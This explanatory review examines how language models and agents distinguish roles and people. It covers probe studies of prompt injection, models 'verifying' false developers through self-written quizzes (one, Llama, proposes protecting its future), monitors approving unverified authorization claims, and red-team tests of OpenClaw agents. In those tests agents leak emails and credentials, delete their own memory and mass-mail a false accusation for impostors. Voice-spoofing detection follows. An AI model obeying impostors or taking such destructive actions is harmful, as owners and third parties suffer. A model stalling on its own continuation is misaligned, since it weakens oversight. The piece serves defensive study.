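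The link between role scores and attack success seems to hold in other models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probe to two newer open models and measured how much untrusted text resembled system text. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B, it was 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On Gemma-4-26B, the gap was smaller, 0.80 against 0.76.

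They call their version of the probe exploratory and warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack may explain some of the gap. Their selection of attacks is another reason for caution, because they replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions to get enough successes. The stronger versions, which presented the hidden instruction as authoritative, made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. Such wording could raise both the score and the success rate without one causing the other.

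The same study suggests that detecting an attack and being influenced by it are separate inside a model. A probe trained to detect injections picked out failed attacks more reliably than successful ones. An obvious attack may be easy both to detect and to refuse. The size of the shift in the model's attention from the trusted task to the untrusted text best predicted whether an attack succeeded, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89. Role scores predicted it much less well.

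High accuracy in predicting an outcome can also come from surface features. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to predict with 97% accuracy whether the model would side with the system message or the user. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of the two messages and which side had which instruction reached 80%. Ye and colleagues made a similar prediction for gpt-oss-20b from its system and user scores, with an AUROC of 0.74 over 160 conflicts. Predictions from text length and from the overall size of the hidden states did worse, but Ye and colleagues did not test predictions from the type of conflict.

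Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, is more sceptical about what probes find. Probes on four open models identified the source of a text with 97.5 to 100% accuracy. But they were almost as accurate at layer 0, the start of the network, and fell to chance when Leong removed the markers around the text, which suggests that they were mostly detecting formatting. In 1,895 trials, pushing the hidden states along the source directions never changed whether a model mentioned a tool. The objection applies less to Ye and colleagues, whose probes excluded the tags themselves and still identified the roles in untagged dialogue. Still, a near-perfect probe score by itself isn't evidence that a model represents where text comes from in any general way.

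Editing models' hidden states directly has had mixed effects. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied a slightly different distinction, between text that a user wants the model to carry out and text that the user only wants it to work on. A probe could read this distinction in two small open models even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues, with an AUROC of about 0.92. The researchers then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and copied the component of the hidden state along the role direction from one request to the other. Doing this in the later layers of Qwen-2.5-7B changed the model's choice of tool 82 to 98% of the time, but doing it in layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice.

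Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the swap can't have carried over a difference in role. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks that the role signal drives behaviour. The direction that separates instructions from data apparently also carries information about the choice of tool, and Yu and colleagues accept that the test doesn't isolate role. In simulated attacks on an agent in a Slack workspace, edits along the role direction left the attack success rate close to its original 35%, while edits along a direction estimated from earlier successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21%.

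The clearest causal result concerns how models recognise their own messages. Li and colleagues edited a few directions at each layer to give a message in the model's own role the internal mark of a user message. All six models they edited then stopped recognising the message as their own. The reverse edit made models claim users' messages as their own, though less consistently. The edits also changed behaviour in some number-guessing games where the model needed to know who had written what to play its part, but was never asked. Nobody has yet shown a similar causal effect for the difference between user text and tool output, which matters when an agent reads a web page.

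There is good evidence that style and plain claims affect how models treat text. The evidence that they do so through a single internal signal for each role is rather weaker. Ye and colleagues tested four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and found that roles were easier to separate in some models than in others, with gpt-oss-20b an especially good case. A linear probe can also miss information that isn't arranged along a direction.

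The probes might still be useful for detecting attacks. The harness has the true tag of every stretch of text, so an operator with access to the hidden states could flag tool output that scores like a user's command. With AUROCs around 0.8, a harmless text would outscore a successful attack in about one comparison out of five, which is good enough to trigger a second check but not to be the only check. Attackers would also adapt. When Yu and colleagues tested a fixed edit against attacks designed to get around it, the attacks' success rate didn't fall at all.

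### Roles are not people

These probes sort text into a handful of roles and don't identify individual people. If Tom imitates Maria in a shared channel, a role probe would presumably give his message a high user score, and that would be correct, because Tom is a user. An agent that took him for Maria would be confusing two users, which is a different mistake from role confusion.

These measurements concern roles, such as user, so they apply to individual people only by analogy. Roles have a marker that senders can't forge, and developers train models to respect it, yet style and unsupported claims can still outweigh it. Individuals often have no such marker, so it would be surprising if models identified them more carefully than they identify roles.

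None of these studies tested that, however. A model might keep track of individual speakers in some other way, and how well anyone can recognise or imitate a particular writer is a separate question about style. To test whether a model tracks speakers, researchers could adapt the role probe. They could attach different user IDs to identical neutral messages, train a probe on the difference, and apply it to messages in which one user (Tom) imitates another (Maria). If the hidden states followed the ID, the model would at least be registering which account a message came from. If they followed the imitation, Tom would register as Maria even with his own ID attached to the message.

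## Tests of models and running agents with false identities

Researchers can also test models by lying to them about who they are. Abbas and Xu told five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2) that the person typing was one of their developers, and asked whether they could verify it. None accepted the unsupported claim. The four that the researchers reached through ordinary chat services replied that they could not confirm a developer's identity from a conversation.

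### Quizzes that a model writes and grades

Abbas and Xu then asked the models to write ten questions that would separate an original developer from an ordinary user. Abbas and Xu answered with text they had prepared elsewhere, from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and asked for a verdict. They never supplied a login, a signed statement or anything else that a third party could vouch for.

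Claude refused to write the test because it had nothing authoritative to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked some questions but maintained that the answers could show only what the person knew, and it concluded that it couldn't verify the claim. Qwen and Mistral returned "Verified". Qwen greeted the person as a member of its original team and offered to help with the codebase. Llama concluded that it was talking to its original developer and, after one more question, proposed that they "work together" to protect its future.

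A quiz can identify someone only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones and few other people could give the right ones. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset, proprietary metrics and private deployment details, but had no records to check the answers against. It could judge only whether they sounded plausible, presumably by comparing them with the public text it had learned from, and the researchers had studied the same kind of text. A real developer might even do worse, because they would have to decline several of the questions if bound by a confidentiality agreement, and the true story of a failed training run may be less impressive than a well-written guess.

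Abbas and Xu attribute the failure to having one model write the questions, set the standard for a good answer and declare who the person is. They argue that harder questions wouldn't help, because a person can get the answers from a leak, a colleague or another model. Having a second model grade the answers wouldn't help either, unless it could check them against something outside the conversation. They report no runs in which the claimant answered poorly, so it is unclear whether the quizzes filtered anyone out. Qwen and Mistral might have verified anyone who gave long, confident answers.

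The verdicts didn't seem to give the person any new powers. When Abbas and Xu asked what had changed, Qwen and Mistral said that the new status brought no extra access or tools and relaxed no rules. Llama still refused to reveal server names, internal addresses or API keys. It did claim to see its own settings and described a cloud server, but it was running on a Windows machine, and Abbas and Xu treat these statements as invention rather than a leak. The evidence from Qwen and Mistral is limited to what they said about their own permissions, because nobody then gave them a task that only a developer should be able to order.

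The study was also small, covering five models and reporting one outcome for each, without saying how often the researchers repeated a conversation. A model's replies vary from run to run, so the three acceptances out of five don't estimate how many models a false developer could fool, and they are weak evidence for ranking one model above another. Abbas and Xu place their result within a wider problem, that models can change their behaviour in response to claims of identity or permission that nothing outside the conversation confirms. Kulkarni and Tawade described this problem in a June 2026 preprint, *Unverifiable Identity Claims as a Structural Vulnerability in LLMs*.

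### Losing the word "unverified"

A mistaken verdict does more damage if a later step treats it as settled. An agent's summary might record someone as a verified developer, and a later session might read that line with no sign that the model's own judgment was its only source. Abbas and Xu warn about this but didn't observe it. Hu (2026) measured something similar in *Silence Is Endorsement*. Suppose Tom tells Maria's agent that Maria has approved a deletion, and the agent notes that Tom says so and that nobody has checked. By the time another model reads it, the note may contain only the claim that the deletion is authorized.

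Hu tested models as monitors, which read a proposed action and answer "approve" or "refuse". The 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard, were reasonable only if the right person had authorized them. Each action came with one of four notes. The first contained no claim about authorization. The second reported a planning agent's claim that the action was authorized and marked it as unverified. The other two stated as fact that the action was authorized, one with no marking and one with the word "verified" in front.

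Hu tested nine open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two hosted models. The table gives approval rates for seven of the eleven.

| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Bare claim | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
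| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

A bare statement that an action was authorized worked almost as well as one labelled "verified". The label was just a word in the note, since the experiment included no verification. If a system lets senders write such notes, a sender could presumably get the same approvals by typing the word.

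The models differed most in how they handled the warning. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the actions when nobody claimed anything, but only 9% when the note contained a claim marked as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% to 99% between the same two conditions, as if only the mention of authorization counted.

Removing the warning also removed the words that attributed the claim to the planning agent, so either change could have raised the approvals. When Hu varied the wording on Qwen2.5-14B, approval was 87% with a note that only attributed the claim to the requester and 16% with one that said "unverified". For that model at least, the explicit warning mattered much more than the attribution.

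Ordinary processing often removes the warning even without an attacker. Hu had models summarize notes marked as unverified or compress them for storage in memory, and two annotators judged the results. The summaries lost the unverified status in 10–13% of cases and the compressed notes in 36–90%, depending on the model. When a summarizer and a memory compressor ran in sequence before the monitor, the monitor's approval rate for risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. A better summarizer kept some wording about verification 98% of the time, but the approval rate was still 43–48%. In typical examples, it moved the caveat to the end, after a main clause stating that the action was authorized.

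The warning also made monitors refuse legitimate requests, so keeping it would not be a full solution. Hu included 16 harmless requests, and the three monitors in the sequence test rejected between 47% and 100% of them with the warning in place. They rejected none after the summaries had removed it. The warning had made the monitors more cautious about all requests but no better at telling legitimate ones from illegitimate ones. Telling the monitors to require explicit verification worked for two of the Qwen models, made a third worse, and sharply lowered Llama's approval of harmless requests even when the note included the word "verified".

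On two sets of requests that other researchers had written, adding an unsupported claim of authorization had a smaller effect, raising average approval from 16% to 30% for harmful prompts and from 53% to 74% for unsafe uses of tools. Most of the monitors were small, and a forced choice between two words simplifies how an agent decides. Hu recommends attaching verification status to a claim as a separate field that software can carry forward unchanged, but didn't build such a system.

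### Strangers who don't pretend to be anyone

In a two-week test by Shapira and colleagues in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break live OpenClaw agents. Each agent had a virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access, so it could carry out instructions it accepted. The agents communicated with their owners, the researchers and each other over Discord and email. The agent Ash ran on the open model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

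The set-up went against the OpenClaw developers' security advice to keep untrusted people out of channels where they can message an agent. If the deployment had followed this advice, most of the Discord attacks would have failed before reaching a model.

Some of the researchers got agents to comply without using a false identity. Doug and Mira ran commands, listed directories and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their owner, mostly without asking why. Another researcher complained to Ash about a missing email, said time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the full text of nine emails.

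In an impersonation test, the effect of a false identity is the difference between what an agent does for a stranger and what it does for the same stranger using the owner's name. If an agent gives private emails to anyone who seems to be in a hurry, an impostor who gets them in the owner's name hasn't shown that the name made a difference. In Hu's condition with no claim, which provides the baseline, Mistral-7B approved 92% of risky actions, so a claim could raise that rate by at most eight percentage points.

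Requests that an agent should refuse from anyone reveal little about whether it can tell who is instructing it. One researcher sent an agent imitation configuration commands and tags that purported to switch off its safety rules, and asked for, among other things, instructions for starting a car without its key. The agent refused more than 14 variations and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority." The principle is right, but an agent with no concept of authority might also have refused these requests because of their content. An identity test needs requests that are acceptable from the owner but not from anyone else, such as an instruction to shut down.

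### A changed display name

The attack in which an agent deleted its own files for a false owner came closer to such a test. The agent was called Ash, and its real owner is called Chris. A researcher first asked Ash repeatedly for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused to deal with that account any further. The researcher then changed the account's display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which hadn't changed, and refused.

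The attack succeeded when the researcher tried the same false name in a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its suspicions. Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. It also complied with a request to shut down, and the researcher renamed it and reassigned administrative control.

Ash had established only that "Chris" was using the account it had just refused. This is a weaker finding than recognising that the person wasn't Chris, and is similar to knowing that the other party in a conversation hasn't changed. In the new channel, Ash had no previous messages to compare with. Discord gives an account the same user ID in both places, so the evidence that exposed the impostor the first time was probably available the second time too, but Ash had no stored ID for the real Chris to check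 it against.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's standing instructions. This would probably have helped, though they don't report trying it. In the first attempt, Ash had already marked the account as suspicious, so the available IDs were not the only difference between the two attempts. The attempts therefore don't show how Ash would have treated a stranger with a new account and a clean record who took Chris's name in the shared channel. A harness that compared the IDs itself would remove this uncertainty, because the check would no longer depend on the model making it.

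The same method worked again on Ash about nine days later. A researcher posing as Chris reported an invented emergency, in which a named person was threatening to harm him and others, and told Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash sent the accusation to its entire mailing list and beyond, and within minutes several study participants wrote to ask about it. Restoring a backup, which can recover deleted files, couldn't undo this harm because people had already read the false accusation. Ash also tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension.

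### A colleague's name on an email

Varonis, a company that sells data security, ran a similar test by email with different models, described in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026). An OpenClaw agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 managed a mailbox full of realistic but invented business documents. Someone calling himself Dan, the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for access credentials during a supposed production problem. The agent found the mock credentials and sent them to him. In another test, the agent answered a casual request for the latest customer data with an export covering 247 companies.

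The researchers ran each test twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with added instructions to be wary of phishing and verify senders before acting. The agent failed both tests either way. Unlike Ash, it had direct evidence against the claim, because the email hadn't come from Dan's company address. Varonis blames the apparent emergency for the leaked credentials, and points to the agent's reasoning afterwards, in which it acknowledged breaking its instructions. But the request for customer data succeeded just as easily without an emergency, so urgency can't be the whole explanation. A model's later account of its own mistake is also poor evidence of what caused it.

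The same agent was much better at spotting technical tricks. When a malicious application asked it to sign in through Google, the agent looked up where the sign-in would lead, judged the site suspicious and stopped. With the extra instructions, it also immediately rejected a fake gift-card page. Varonis concludes that agents are good at spotting suspicious links but poor at judging who is asking. That fits these four tests, but it is a broad conclusion to draw from so few. Varonis also writes that the extra instructions measurably reduced the rate of compromise, but gives no rates.

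### What a single success can show

The deletion of Ash's files in the study by Shapira and colleagues proves that an agent with that model, software and configuration could accept an impostor because of a name and a tone. The study wasn't meant to estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the study didn't document every failed attempt, so the success rate can't be calculated.

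Agents that seem alike can also behave differently. Doug and Mira ran on the same model, and one researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it. Their memories and previous conversations differed, which may explain why, but testing only one of them would have given the wrong impression of the other. Doug later warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira announced that it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files.

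A few refusals are even weaker evidence of how often an agent accepts impostors than a few successful attacks are. If an agent refuses two impostors in two independent attempts, the usual 95% standard can't rule out an acceptance rate as high as 78%, because an agent with that rate would refuse both about one time in twenty. To show by the same standard that the rate is below 1%, testers would need around 300 refusals in a row. Even a 1% rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. For an agent that anyone can message, the most important thing to know may therefore be that an attack is possible at all.

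To measure error rates properly, testers would have to send the same requests many times from owners and from strangers, with and without the owner's name, and start a new conversation each time. None of these studies did this with running agents. Developers have also released newer models since most of the tests, and the results may not apply to them.

### The owner who is locked out

A fair test has to count both how often an agent accepts an impostor and how often it refuses its real owner, because an agent that refused everybody would never accept an impostor but would be useless to its owner. Accepting an impostor usually gets more attention because the damage is visible, but refusing the owner can be just as serious when the owner is trying to stop something.

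Shapira and colleagues tried a version of this on Doug and Mira, two agents owned by Andy. A researcher emailed both agents from a personal address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. The researcher asked them to ignore the impostor until he recovered his credentials. Both agents called this attempted manipulation and refused.

The two agents were right, but their check couldn't have shown that. They asked on Discord, Andy's account answered, "I am still me, your creator," and both treated this as proof. A thief in control of the account would have written much the same thing, so the reply had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave them no useful evidence. Each agent also took the other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

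The researcher then offered to send a photograph or answer questions. Doug objected that this would let the sender "define what counts as proof". This sound objection applies equally to Qwen's quiz, where the model chose the proof and had no better basis for it. But Doug and Mira had no other method to offer. If Andy really had lost his accounts, he would have had no way to convince them, and both agents would have kept obeying the thief.

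Refusing a request normally leaves things as they were, and a genuine owner can try again later. But when two people both claim to be the owner, refusing one means continuing to obey the other. The agent could stop taking irreversible actions for either of them until somebody settles the dispute by other means. However, anyone who can send an email could then use a false alarm to bring the agent to a halt. Pausing only deletions, payments and changes of control would limit the disruption, and a real owner can often wait a day for those.

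Settling the dispute requires something the owner arranged beforehand, such as a recovery code kept on paper or a colleague whose account the agent already knows. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often can't reach a trusted third party outside the platforms that may have been compromised. Doug and Mira could ask whoever was using the Discord account who they were, but they had no independent way of finding Andy.

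In spring 2026, impostors took over Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support tool, which was meant to help people who had lost access to their own accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the targets included the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. In a video that the attackers released, the tool agreed to link an account to a new email address supplied by the person asking, then sent a one-time code to that address. The code could confirm only that this person could read mail at the new address, not that they owned the account.

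Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the failure differently. It says that the AI tool itself "worked properly" but that, because of a bug, separate code did not check whether the email address matched the one on the account before sending a reset link. If this is right, the incident is poor evidence about how well models judge people, because the decisive error was in ordinary software. The attackers' video suggests that the assistant was also too willing to help. The two accounts are compatible, and in both of them nothing reliably prevented a stranger from obtaining a reset.

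According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General, the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and 20,225 people were affected. Meta calls its figure for Nebraska an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners, and the total may also be an upper bound for the same reason. Even with its own logs, Meta couldn't fully separate owners from attackers afterwards. A company spokesman said on 1 June that the problem was fixed, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that more users lost access the next day.

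Accounts with a second authentication factor seem to have been safe. Meta wrote in its letter that the impostors could log in only where the owner hadn't turned one on, and the attackers said their method failed against accounts that had one. Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to make it check every email address against the account's existing information. That should keep out strangers who supply their own address, but an owner who has also lost access to the old address will still need another way to prove their identity.

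## The record of voice and face recognition under spoofing

Few researchers have tested running agents against impostors, and their samples are small. Speech engineers have far more data. Since 2015 they have held public challenges, called ASVspoof, in which teams build software to reject copied and artificial voices. The latest edition scored detectors on about 680,000 recordings. Other people can collect samples of a voice and imitate it, as they can with a writing style, so the challenges show what happens when a system recognizes people by a trait that others have started to copy.

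### How a voice verifier works

Suppose Maria's bank lets her log in by voice. She enrols by recording a few sentences, which a neural network called a speaker encoder turns into a list of numbers describing her voice. When a caller later claims to be Maria, the encoder makes a second list from the caller's speech. The system measures how closely the two lists match, usually with cosine similarity, which is at most 1. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the bank accepts the caller.

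The encoder learns from many recordings of many people. Training pushes it to give similar numbers to recordings of the same person and different numbers to recordings of different people, regardless of other differences such as the words or the microphone. The task never requires it to distinguish sound that came from a person from sound that came from a computer.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a speaker verifier against cloned voices. They trained a verifier of a common design on a public collection of over a million utterances and set its threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01% among ordinary speakers. They then used three free programs to clone the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, with 20 minutes of speech from each. The verifier accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the cloned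 speech, depending on the program. The clones' average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Hong and colleagues say that cloned voices can easily get past commercial verifiers, but they trained the verifier in this experiment themselves. A bank's product might do better or worse. Still, the gap is very large, since their verifier accepted roughly one in two clones but only one in 10,000 strangers.

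A stricter threshold would keep out more clones, but it would also refuse Maria more often, because her scores fall in much the same range as theirs. Engineers therefore added a second program, a spoofing detector, which estimates whether a recording is genuine human speech, whoever the speaker is. The caller must pass both checks. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, considers voice verifiers so vulnerable that they need such a detector. He also warns that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake, so adding one means refusing more real customers.

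### Four kinds of attack

- **Replay:** the attacker plays a recording of the real person.
- **Speech synthesis:** software reads a text aloud in the person's voice.
- **Voice conversion:** software changes one speaker's voice into another's and keeps the words.
- **Adversarial noise:** the attacker adds a calculated distortion to a fake, which changes the score that the verifier or the detector gives it.

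A bank can make replay harder by asking the caller to say a random sentence, since the attacker is unlikely to have a recording of it. This doesn't help against synthesis or conversion, which can produce any sentence. Human mimics can also impersonate the victim, but *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) explains that researchers have paid more attention to replay, synthesis and conversion because anyone can carry them out with ordinary devices and software. Some current programs need only a few seconds of the victim's speech.

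### The challenges from 2015 to 2021

The first ASVspoof challenge, in 2015, covered speech synthesis and voice conversion. The organisers gave the teams examples of five attacks to train on, then tested their detectors on those five and on five new ones. The best detector had an equal error rate of about 0.4% on the known attacks and 2.0% on the new ones. Nearly all the difference came from one program, MaryTTS, on which the detector's error rate was about 8.5%. MaryTTS joins together pieces of real recordings, whereas the other programs computed the sound wave from a description of the speech. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise traces of that computation, which were absent from MaryTTS's output.

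The 2017 edition switched to replay attacks, using more than 18,000 recordings, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Replayed speech is human speech, so a detector has to find traces of the loudspeaker or the room instead of synthesis. The lowest equal error rate was 6.7%.

By 2019 neural networks were generating much more natural speech, and the organisers added such speech to the attacks. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), their overview, reports that 63 teams took part and more than half beat the two baseline detectors. The edition also introduced a tandem cost measure, which counts the errors of the verifier and detector together, since a fake that the detector misses does no harm if the verifier rejects it. On synthesis and conversion, the lowest equal error rate was about 0.2%, even though most of the test attacks were absent from the training data.

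That number was impressive, but it came from recordings with little background noise and none of the damage that phone lines and file compression cause. The collections may also have contained accidental clues. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) notes that detectors can use differences in the length of silences, which have nothing to do with how a computer makes speech. An attacker could remove such a clue with ordinary audio software.

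The 2021 edition put the recordings through telephone systems and compression, and added a separate task for fake speech like that posted online. The best equal error rates were about 1.3% for telephone speech and 15.6% for the online fakes. The organisers now recorded replay attacks in real rooms instead of simulating them, and the best rate for these was 24%.

These results don't show a trend over time, because each edition had its own attacks, recording conditions and rules, and the official measure changed twice. The rise from 0.2% to 15.6% in two years mostly reflects a harder test and doesn't mean that detectors got worse. It suggests that the low 2019 figure depended heavily on the conditions of that year's test.

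### ASVspoof 5

The fifth edition, held in 2024, changed the speakers, the attacks and the rules. Earlier editions used around 100 speakers recorded under studio conditions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a new collection with almost 2,000 speakers, who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. The organisers cut the silence from the start and end of each test recording, which removed one accidental clue.

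The organisers also let the people who built the fakes test them on a set of trial detectors and adjust their programs based on the results. Some fakes then went through one or both of two filters, one designed to mislead detectors and the other to mislead verifiers. The organisers compressed part of the test set, in some cases with a neural network. None of the 16 attacks in the test set appeared in the training data.

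The teams could enter under closed rules, which allowed only the official training data, or open rules, which allowed models trained on large outside collections of speech. The organisers' baselines, two detectors that had done well in earlier editions, had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entries reached 8.6% under the closed rules and 2.6% under the open ones, so the teams had reversed most of the rise in errors since those editions, and training on more speech had helped a great deal.

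The official measure was a detection cost instead of the equal error rate. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings would be fake and that accepting a fake would be ten times as bad as refusing a genuine speaker. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, so the detection cost is 1.9 times the false rejection rate plus the false acceptance rate. For example, a detector that refuses 2% of genuine speakers and accepts 4% of fakes scores 0.078, and one that accepts everything scores 1. The best entries scored 0.24 under the closed rules and 0.075 under the open ones.

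In a fuller evaluation, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) broke these results down by attack. Under the closed rules, the hardest attack was MaryTTS, the program that had caused most of the trouble in 2015, and the easiest were two of the newest synthesis programs. More advanced attacks apparently aren't always harder to detect, so an old program could fool a bank that had prepared only for the latest ones. Under the open rules, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks, and the hardest was YourTTS, a free program that can copy a voice from a short sample. The better half of the detectors had a median cost of 0.33 on YourTTS, several times the winner's overall cost.

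Compression also caused difficulty, and neural compression caused the most, probably because it leaves traces in genuine speech that resemble those of synthesis. Wang and colleagues suggest that such traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and that researchers may need to reconsider what counts as a fake. If phones and meeting software routinely rebuild or clean up voices with neural networks, a genuine call from Maria will contain some artificial speech.

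A second task combined the detector with a speaker verifier. The organisers' verifier had an equal error rate of 5% when the impostors were other real people, and a much higher one against fakes. On an error score that counts both kinds of impostor, where lower is better, the verifier alone scored 0.69. Adding one of the baseline detectors lowered this only to 0.68, so the detector barely helped against attacks it hadn't seen. The best system under the open rules scored 0.076. The benefit of a spoofing detector therefore varies widely, and a bank can't tell how well its own works just from having installed it.

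### Choosing the threshold in advance

The official ranking used each detector's score at the threshold that worked best for it on the test recordings. Nobody can choose a threshold that way in real use, because it requires knowing which recordings are fake. The organisers therefore also scored each detector at a threshold they had fixed beforehand.

The fixed threshold of about −0.64 was meant for scores that are logarithms of likelihood ratios. The winner of the open condition produced scores from 0 to 1, so it accepted every recording, including every fake, and its cost was 1 instead of 0.075. The third-placed team had converted its scores to log-likelihood ratios, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.14.

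Rescaling the scores largely fixed the winner's problem, and the teams weren't required to submit likelihood ratios, so the problem isn't evidence of a bad detector. But it means the headline results describe how well a detector separates real from fake once somebody has found the right threshold. A bank has to set its own threshold using old recordings, and the next attack may produce scores in a different range.

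### Speech from outside the challenge

After the challenge, the organisers invited the five teams that did best under the open rules to test their detectors on other collections of recordings. Four accepted and ran their detectors unchanged. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings.

| Source of the recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
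| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthesis and conversion | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone speech | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, online fakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

Most of these fakes were older than the ones the detectors had just handled well, so better synthesis probably doesn't explain the errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of a particular collection along with the general signs of fake speech.

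Better training data partly helps with this. Wang and colleagues trained one detector design on data from different ASVspoof editions and tested it on 14 collections. Its pooled equal error rate was 26% after training on the 2015 data, 22% with the 2019 data and 15% with the ASVspoof 5 data. The best combination had a rate just under 13%. Training on ASVspoof 5 alone gave 2.5% on the internet recordings of celebrities, much lower than any of the four challenge entries, but the same detector got more than a fifth of its decisions wrong on several other collections.

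Detectors have done worse in tests with more recent generators. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten synthesis and conversion programs, most of them from 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more, where guessing would give 50%. Against one voice conversion program, the lowest rate was 41%. Modern training data did not guarantee a low error rate, since the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 data had rates of 29% and 52%.

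Sharma and Wang added noise, compression and speed changes to the fakes but not to the genuine recordings, so a detector could score well by reacting to the noise. Adding white noise lowered the best detector's error rate from 27% to 17%. The 27% on unprocessed fakes is more reliable, and it supports the same conclusion.

Hong and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy with a detector they had trained. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning programs in its training data, and 25% on fakes from eight other programs. The second test had only 326 recordings, mostly fakes from closed or demonstration systems, so the exact rate is uncertain. Background noise raised the detector's error rate to 16%, but training with added noise brought it down to 2.6%. Developers can't prepare a detector for unreleased cloning programs in the same way, because they have no fakes from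 those programs to train on.

Commercial detectors seem to be considerably better than these. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about one company's detector, cites an academic leaderboard on which four rival products have equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on the ASVspoof 5 test data. The company reports a rate below 0.15% for its own product. The best entry in the 2024 challenge had a rate of 2.6%, but the rules limited what entrants could train on. Companies that test a product later don't face those limits, and may have studied speech from the programs that generated the test's fake speech. The results are good evidence that detectors can become very accurate on attacks their developers have had time to study.

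A second paper from the company, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), describes an outside benchmark with current audio. Nine of the 11 publicly available detectors were between 48% and 63% accurate (guessing would give 50%), and one of them labeled every recording fake. The paper attributes the low accuracy to training data from 2019 and earlier. The company has an interest in showing that free detectors fail, but the finding agrees with Sharma and Wang's.

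Error rates also vary with the program the attacker uses, which an average doesn't show. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall equal error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, but the rates for individual attacks run from 0.5% to 7.7%. YourTTS was again the hardest attack, two years after the challenge. On another collection, the same detector's rate was 0.03%. An attacker who can try several programs will use the one that works best, so the rate for the hardest attack is a better guide to security than the average. Even that rate understates the risk if the attacker has a program that isn't in the test.

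*Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* shows that further training one component of a speech synthesis program raises the error rates of existing detectors, while the quality of the speech stays about the same. The researchers stress that the new speech may still differ detectably from real speech, and that the detectors may simply rely on the old differences. This fits the history since 2015, in which detectors have usually learned to detect an attack after training on examples of it. A bank that relies on voice recognition still has to worry about attacks before then. King regards fakes from an unfamiliar kind of generator as a fundamental problem for detection.

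### Faces and fingerprints

Fingerprint readers failed against copied traits much earlier. In 2002 the cryptographer Tsutomu Matsumoto and his colleagues at Yokohama National University moulded artificial fingers from gelatin, and all 11 of the readers they tested accepted them. Gelatin is cheap and soft, and it behaved enough like skin to defeat sensors meant to reject hard plastic copies.

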